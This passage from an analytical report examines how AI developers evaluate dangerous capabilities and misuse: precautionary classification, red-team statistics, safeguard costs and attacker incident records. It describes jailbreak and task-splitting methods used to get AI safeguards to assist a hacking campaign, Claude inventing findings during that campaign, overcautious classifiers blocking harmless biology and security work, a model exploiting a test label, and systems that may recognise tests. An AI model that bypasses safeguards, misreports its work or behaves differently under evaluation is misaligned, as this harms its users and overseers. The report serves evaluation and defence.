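Pessimistic assumptions about attackers can also make an AI system look safer than it is. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without the system and 15% of the time with it, so the system adds five percentage points. If an evaluator overestimates attackers' skill and puts their success rate without the system at 14%, the system seems to add only one point.

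The opposite error can happen too. The EPA estimated benzene's risk partly from the number of cancers among workers who handled it. A physician hired by industry argued that the agency had underestimated how many of those workers would have developed cancer anyway. He concluded that its estimate of the added risk was ten times too high.

Overestimating the baseline can make the added risk look smaller or larger, depending on what the evaluator has measured. If they know how often attackers succeed with the system, a higher baseline reduces the apparent uplift. It increases the apparent uplift if they know only the percentage increase, as in the ransomware example, where the AI system increased the number of attacks by 30% and a higher baseline therefore meant more additional attacks. An evaluator can't follow an instruction to "use the pessimistic figure" without first working out whether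 that is the high or the low one.

### What the developer learns afterwards

An attack may show a developer that it released a system too readily, but a developer that withholds a system never finds out whether releasing it would have led to an attack, so nothing corrects it if it was too cautious.

Drug regulators also face this difficulty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from approving a bad drug compared with the harm from rejecting a good one, partly to avoid blame. They also note that we often learn about a drug's risks only after it goes on sale. Regulators therefore don't get this evidence about the drugs they reject.

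Suppose a developer thinks the annual chance of a serious attack using its system is either 1% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely. If it releases the system and five years pass without an attack, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 26%. If it withholds the system, the probability stays at 50% unless other evidence comes in.

This argument better supports a limited release, such as access for vetted users through a monitored interface. That produces some evidence at lower risk than publishing dangerous weights, although vetted users may behave very differently from attackers. The argument doesn't justify publishing such weights to see what happens, because the developer can't undo that.

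Pessimistic rules can also discourage testing. Finkel explains that when an agency says it will use only the animal study with the highest risk estimate, a company has little reason to pay for another study, because the result can raise the official estimate but never lower it. A developer has just as little reason to run another test if it has already decided to treat the system as dangerous whatever the result.

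### When caution is cheap

Early caution adds much less to the developer's expected loss if the developer can use the time to find out more. Suppose that, when choosing between light and strict safeguards, the developer could delay the release by a month, adding 2 to its loss, and learn for certain whether it faces novices or a skilled group. It would then choose the best safeguards for that attacker, so its expected loss would be 2 + 20p.

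The delay is the best choice if the probability of a skilled group is between 5% and 80%. Strict safeguards on their own weren't worthwhile until the probability reached 20%, so a delay makes sense at a much lower probability. The developer doesn't have to exaggerate the probability to justify it. A less reliable test would narrow the range, and a developer who couldn't learn anything from the delay would have no reason to delay.

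ARC Evals used similar reasoning in a 2024 protocol. The protocol recommended very cautious thresholds for the first round of tests because those tests were uncertain and a developer that crossed a threshold could pause to gather more information. The developer would often delay and design better tests before paying for expensive protections it might not need. The protocol also gave a "very conservative" lower limit. A system that scored below one hour on a measure based on how long tasks take people was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The best systems have long since passed one hour by METR's later measurements, which use a different method.

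The protocol warned that developers might come under intense pressure to design the second round of tests to give the answer they wanted. It called for independent experts to examine the new tests and their results, and for the public to be able to do so where possible.

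## What developers did when they could not rule a capability out

ARC Evals expected a developer whose system crossed a cautious threshold to pause and design better tests. But on several occasions when Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't tell whether a system had a dangerous capability, they added the protections that the capability would call for, released the system and continued testing. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a system as having a dangerous capability because nobody could show that it didn't.

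### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

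Opus 4 clearly did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, including some about acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of anything they had tested. Anthropic didn't extend the precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and wasn't near the threshold.

None of this showed that a science graduate with Opus 4 could make a weapon. Anthropic was also unsure how many such attackers there were, and how long they would need the system before it helped them much. Anthropic explains that its policy required the stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a system was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so it applied them. If the policy had required them only after someone demonstrated the capability, the same results would have led to the opposite decision.

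Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it expected later systems to need them and wanted to practise running them first. This reason would hold even if Opus 4 was harmless. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

Anthropic's choice of which attacker to plan for shaped its protections. Experts told the company that making these weapons involves long processes that often fail, so an AI system would mostly help through repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards, rather than on hiding single facts such as the formula for sarin. It installed classifiers, which are AI systems that read what users send and receive and block harmful exchanges. At first, these covered only biological weapons.

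By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, a much more capable system, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That bears out Anthropic's expectation that it would soon need the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4 already needed them.

### OpenAI's rating in biology

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and software by itself, as High in biology as a precaution. High refers to how much a model could help novices, and gpt-oss stayed below that level a month later. OpenAI was still giving this rating as a precaution in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes OpenAI's tests and safeguards for a far stronger system, concluded that the company should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High.

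OpenAI thinks that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. It tested this with four sets of written questions, each with its own threshold. It set three thresholds at about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the one for tacit knowledge at the score experts reached by consensus.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
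|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI uses the last column to allow for refusals, and by that measure Astra passed three of the four thresholds. The tacit-knowledge result depends on this adjustment, which adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. If Astra had guessed among four answers on those 16 questions, it would have scored about 70% and missed the 80% threshold. It needed to get ten of them right to pass. It got about 38 of the other 44 right, so it probably would have passed if it had tried to answer them.

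But OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures are close to saturation, meaning they no longer separate one system from the next, and it may retire both. A system that outscores experts on written questions may also be little help to a novice doing laboratory work. OpenAI says that studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion. So the evidence hasn't confirmed the rating or given OpenAI a reason to drop it.

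The next level, Critical, covers helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. It came closest when predicting which altered viral shells would package successfully, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult.

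It also retired an older test after finding a flaw. The system was supposed to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were, but some versions had noticed a label containing "single_true" and worked out that there was only one.

In November 2026 OpenAI again rated new systems, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident.

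### Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

OpenAI resolved its doubts about hacking much faster. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

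This definition does not include the attacker's skill, because the system would supply it. OpenAI planned for malicious users and for unauthorised harmful actions by the system itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High system before release, and for a Critical system during development as well. In response to the suspicion, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

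On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous system and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser that had only opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

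This is the clearest case in which later evidence supported the caution, although the same company made both judgements, and the Astra result cannot show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was already High seven months earlier. The difference from biology is mostly practical, because OpenAI could let Astra break into a computer it owned and see whether the attack worked, but no developer can let a novice finish a biological weapon.

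Outside tests of the next version were more mixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that would have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model that Irregular tested broke into a fully protected target, and none solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. These results are compatible with OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems, but they mean that a Critical model can still fail against the best defences.

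### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying system above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The company reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5.

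To judge how close a system is to CB-2, Anthropic gives it to teams of experts and has graders assess their reports. In November 2026 it published results for Mythos 5.2, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes at length. One task concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the system, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the system often exaggerated how new an idea was.

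The system had nearly doubled the time it saved, which matters if the threshold is about speed, but there was much less to worry about if the threshold is about whether the plans would work. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic should make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated version of the threshold for new weapons, so people comparing verdicts from before and after the update may be comparing different tests.

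When Anthropic discussed the third version of its safety policy, from February 2026, it accepted that evaluations may not clearly separate safe systems from dangerous ones. A developer may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity", where results neither rule out the danger nor establish it. This is especially likely in biology because nobody can ethically run the whole process as a test.

When a capability can't be ruled out, a threshold that describes a finished weapon makes evaluators more likely to conclude that a system hasn't crossed it. They need evidence about nearly every step to conclude that it has, but only one step that looks missing or doubtful to conclude that it hasn't. Suppose that making a new weapon takes five steps, and evaluators think the system has an independent 80% chance of helping enough with each. The chance that it can help enough with all five is only 33%. The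 evaluators would reasonably report that it probably hasn't crossed the threshold, even though they expect it to remove four of the five obstacles.

One proposal is to keep the high thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck and depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes people with the system's help or how often a person has to correct the system. The developer would say in advance what each level triggers and, if a system exceeded one, would have to explain any decision not to add protections. For instance, if Anthropic had set a level at ten working days saved, Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded it but Opus 5.5 would not have.

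A long list of warning levels could trigger many expensive precautions with little effect on risk, because removing one bottleneck may not matter if another still stops the attacker. Someone also has to choose the ten-day figure. Anthropic already applies strong biological safeguards to systems it places below CB-2, so warning levels might not have made those systems any safer. The main benefit of warning levels would be that outsiders could see beforehand what evidence leads to which precaution, and could object if the developer ignored that evidence.

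### What the precautions cost

Anthropic has published the most figures on honest users who run into the safeguards. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky subjects to a weaker system, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't the rate of mistakes.

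An average can also hide how unevenly safeguards affect users. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4% of all sessions, and 90% of those sessions are about biology or security. If these fields account for 5% of all sessions, the safeguards interrupt 72% of the sessions in them and only about 0.4% of other sessions.

Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistakes, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all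 the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

Cuts this large suggest that the original settings blocked a lot of harmless work. But a developer can reduce blocks either by making its classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by letting more of both through, which weakens the safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would mean that it made the classifier more accurate.

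Independent testers have measured how well safeguards resist attack, but not how many honest users they turn away. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's tests, reports that attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. At 2.9%, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming they weren't banned first. One success might not help them much, since Anthropic's experts thought an attacker would need help over a long period.

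The companies have been vaguer about computing costs. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead". OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers use it with tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as having a "significant compute cost". Neither description is precise enough to use in calculating whether a precaution is worthwhile.

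Security researchers have lost some access to the best systems. Anthropic offers everyone a version of its system with strong safeguards, called Fable, and offers the same underlying system as Mythos to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. GPT-6.2 is more capable, but OpenAI tightened the default restrictions further for users without special access. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that this limits legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new systems are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

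The restrictions may also fail to keep these abilities from attackers if a comparable model is on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after limiting a comparable system, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted security teams, and concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That is a sensible assumption for a bank planning its defences, but attackers have those tools only if they get past the safeguards. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response.

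Delays are harder to attribute to a classification. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and didn't restart its largest run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent: the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI would have had to repair its training environment after the attack even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor.

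A developer can also release a system sooner by accepting that its safeguards will wrongly block more requests. Anthropic says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the system quickly as well as safely. If it had waited until its classifiers made fewer mistakes, everyone outside the vetted groups would have gone without the system in the meantime, including the large majority whose sessions never set off a safeguard.

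## What tests, trials and incident records can establish about human attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they couldn't show that a capability was absent. We can calculate how much testing that would take. Suppose testers make 300 harmful requests and the system never gives a harmful answer. If it would really answer a fraction p of such requests, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% confidence the testers can't exclude a rate of up to 1%. After n clean trials the upper limit is

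1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

At a rate of 1%, a million requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but red teams often write a few templates and vary the wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction. If the 300 requests came from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 88 independent requests. The upper limit would then be over 3%.

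The formula also holds only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers. If they don't, clean results put no limit on how often attackers succeed. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most real users aren't attackers, though, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a better comparison.

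### When testers can call a capability absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the title's question as a statistical test. The developer states the highest success rate it would tolerate, and testers call the capability absent only if their results would be unlikely at that rate. For a threshold of 1%, 299 trials without a success keep the risk of a false all-clear below 5%. A developer who tests ten capabilities needs a stricter standard, because ten separate 5% risks can combine into about a 40% chance of at least one false all-clear. If it divides the 5% equally among the ten, it needs 528 trials without a success for each.

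Such a test can also fail a safe system. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, there is a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few successes. They can save trials by checking the evidence as they go and stopping once it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this would take up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

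Kaur calculates how much a single result can change what a developer believes. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to answer 0.1% or 0.05% of harmful requests. If the system answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to 7%.

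The table gives the number of clean, independent trials that different claims require. The last two columns compare each rate with half that rate.

| Harmful rate | Less than a 5% chance of a clean run at this rate | Halve the odds of this rate | Cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |

The last column applies to a developer that starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the first row but only one in the second. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, even a clean result can't halve the odds of any rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that requests for help with weapons are rarer than that, because nobody has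 measured well how often they occur.

These figures are high partly because it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate. Cutting the odds of a 1% rate a hundredfold relative to a 0.5% rate takes 915 trials without a harmful answer. It would take 459 if the alternative were a system that never gave a harmful answer.

A skilled red team can learn more from a single failure than an unskilled one can. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and a team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failure lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to 10%. If the method instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, one failure would lower it only to 40%. Testers therefore need to try their method on a system that they know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often the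 method works on them. Kaur also warns that a hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each responds to the last answer.

Finding a harmful answer can be evidence for the lower of two rates. One harmful answer in 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one, because at 1% we would expect about five. But if the testers can reproduce that answer, it also shows that the system is capable of the harmful behaviour, which no number of clean runs could rule out.

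### Forecasting answers too rare to see in a test

Testers can learn more from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't produced one in the test. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests.

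Suppose the best request in a hundred gets a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the best in a thousand does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the best in 10,000 will work once in 100 tries and the best in 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tested only a thousand requests would probably have seen no harmful answers, but could still forecast that some of the next 100,000 would work quite often.

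Jones and colleagues assume this kind of pattern because, according to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to predict record floods, the largest values in many kinds of data follow it. They fit a line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p), where p is the probability that a request works, and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

The method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a more realistic experiment with full answers, the method predicted whether the best request would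 work in more than half of attempts, and it was right 75% of the time.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, but a popular system may receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets of requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when they fail, so the method better predicts what many careless users will find by accident than what one determined attacker will find.

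### Why a failed test doesn't limit capability

These limits are specific to the method the testers used. A thousand more trials of GPT-4 Turbo with its original tools wouldn't have revealed how much more it could do with better ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a system. A system that can do most parts of a task might learn the missing part from instructions or examples in the prompt.

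They are more hopeful about human misuse, but testers' advantage over attackers often comes from private access to the system, which attackers would also have if they stole the weights. A developer that relies on this advantage therefore needs evidence about its security as well as its test results.

Kaur's calculations suggest that Barnett and Thiergart go slightly too far when they say that a failed evaluation isn't strong evidence on its own. If a red team reliably draws a capability out of systems known to have it, failing to do so with a similar system is decent evidence that the system lacks the capability. The evidence is weaker if the new system works differently from the reference systems, or behaves differently when it detects a test.

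### When attack success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers also use attack success rates to say that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026) that many of these comparisons use rates that measure different things. In one study, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers had collected 392 answers per request for the new method and scored the one that looked most harmful, while they collected only one for the older method. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent answers would be harmful 98% of the time.

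Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to a Llama 2 system 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded harmful. An earlier study of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best of them on the same system. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the best method's success could have come from repeated attempts.

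Grading errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and an automatic grader classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If its errors are mostly harmless answers marked harmful for one system and harmful answers marked harmless for the other, it might report harmful-answer rates of 60% and 46%. Gray Swan's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from the same tester, but this kind of error could still affect them.

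Some requests in these tests aren't harmful. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. A developer comparing two systems therefore has to give the attacker the same goals, number of attempts and definition of success in both tests, and check how often the grader is wrong about each system. Red teams that only want to find weaknesses don't need to meet these conditions, because one working attack shows that a weakness exists.

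### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI systems of summer 2025, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

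The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial's three core tasks model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but a difference that large could fairly easily be due to chance. More of the AI group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except the final step in assembling DNA, a task for which the AI systems often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated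 YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

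This can still calibrate part of a threat model. A developer who assumed that the chatbots of 2025 made novices ten times as likely to succeed at each laboratory task should lower that figure a lot. The trial also provides a rare measurement of the baseline. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI, overestimating both the baseline and the benefit. But novices found growing cells easier than predicted, even though it depends on practical skills. Developers who build threat models from experts' estimates should expect some to be too high and others too low.

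The trial doesn't show how many people want to make a weapon, or whether they could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps. The researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Some participants barely used the AI systems, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so a more practised user might have gained more.

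The trial is also out of date, and it covered only work done by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three such tasks, one of which was programming a laboratory robot. In a separate check, a robot running code from an OpenAI system assembled DNA. A trial of manual work is less informative about attackers who can give more of that work to a robot.

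Developers have started running smaller trials of newer systems. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices used either Beam or a rival system, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. Reflection says it could conclude only that neither system gives novices material help, because the sample was small and included an outlier. But those limitations are a reason to draw no conclusion. The comparison could show whether Beam helped more than a system already available, but measuring how much either helped would require a group without AI.

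### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks leave more evidence than biological attacks. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that AI posed only a moderate risk, they thought it wasn't letting attackers work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) soon gave a reason to doubt this. It explains how a Chinese state-sponsored group misused the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies.

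The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

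Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools, which fits the expectation that attackers prefer cheap, familiar methods, but AI let the group use those methods against many targets at once.

The campaign didn't test whether novices could do the same, because the group was well resourced, but later cases provide some evidence. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Chinese undergraduates had run an operation producing exploits, and claimed that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to automate several stages of an attack. According to a statement quoted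 in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. These accounts suggest that developers should take unskilled attackers more seriously than Lukošiūtė and Swanda did, but they don't establish how many such attackers there are.

The record can also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as of early September 2026, Google's threat researchers had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. About ten weeks later, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that they had found a system that compared software before and after a security update to work out what had been fixed, then wrote and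 launched an attack, all without human help. A red team that had excluded such attackers because nobody had seen one would have needed a new threat model before the end of the year.

Attackers' wealth is also a poor guide to their budgets. Google described the cost of AI access as one of the main barriers for attackers, but some attackers steal that access. In the worst cases, victims' bills for stolen computing and AI use reached $1 million. A threat model that assumes a small criminal group has a $10,000 budget could greatly underestimate how many attempts the group can make.

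John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Testers who copy methods from past incidents will therefore probably choose roughly the right attacks, but they may run them too slowly and too few times.

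### Who is missing from the record

Companies publish the cases they detect and consider worth describing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A developer who used them to estimate how often attackers let AI run most of an operation would probably get too high a figure.

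Anthropic has also studied a larger group of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write offensive tools such as malware. This sample is less selective than a few case studies, but it still contains only people Anthropic caught. Suppose 1,000 attackers write malware and another 1,000 only research their targets. If Anthropic catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, malware writers will make up 83% of the banned accounts but only half of the attackers.

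Some attackers don't use an AI company's service. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes an espionage group that ran an AI system on computers it had already broken into, where no provider could monitor it. Investigators are also more likely to catch careless attackers. Google found the autonomous attack system because its operator had left a server exposed, and the automated tools attackers now use leave traces that make them easier to detect. A more careful group with better tools might not appear in incident records for years.

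A system's absence from the record is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* reports that only one case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most advanced systems, and that case was an attempt to copy a system's abilities by training on its answers. The safeguards on those systems may have worked, attackers may have found cheaper systems good enough, or Anthropic may have missed other cases. Fable had also been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

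The record on biological attacks contains little besides attempts. WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and in October 2026 the Belfer Center was still making predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. If we count the four years since ChatGPT's release as free of such attacks, the same reasoning that gives 3/n for clean trials gives an upper limit of three attacks every four years. This assumes a constant rate, although the systems available for most of those years were much weaker. If only the most recent year is relevant, the limit is three attacks a year.

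## When the tested system may itself be the adversary

When the danger comes from an AI system itself, the possible adversary is the system being tested, and it may recognise the test. People who plan to misuse a system, by contrast, don't usually take part in testing it.

The developer can either assume the system is hostile and would do harm whenever it detected a good opportunity, or measure the system's propensity to do harm and plan for that.

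A developer who assumes the system is hostile doesn't have to trust its observed good behaviour. If the system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, the developer can release it without knowing what it would try. This is the dominance argument with the system itself as the attacker.

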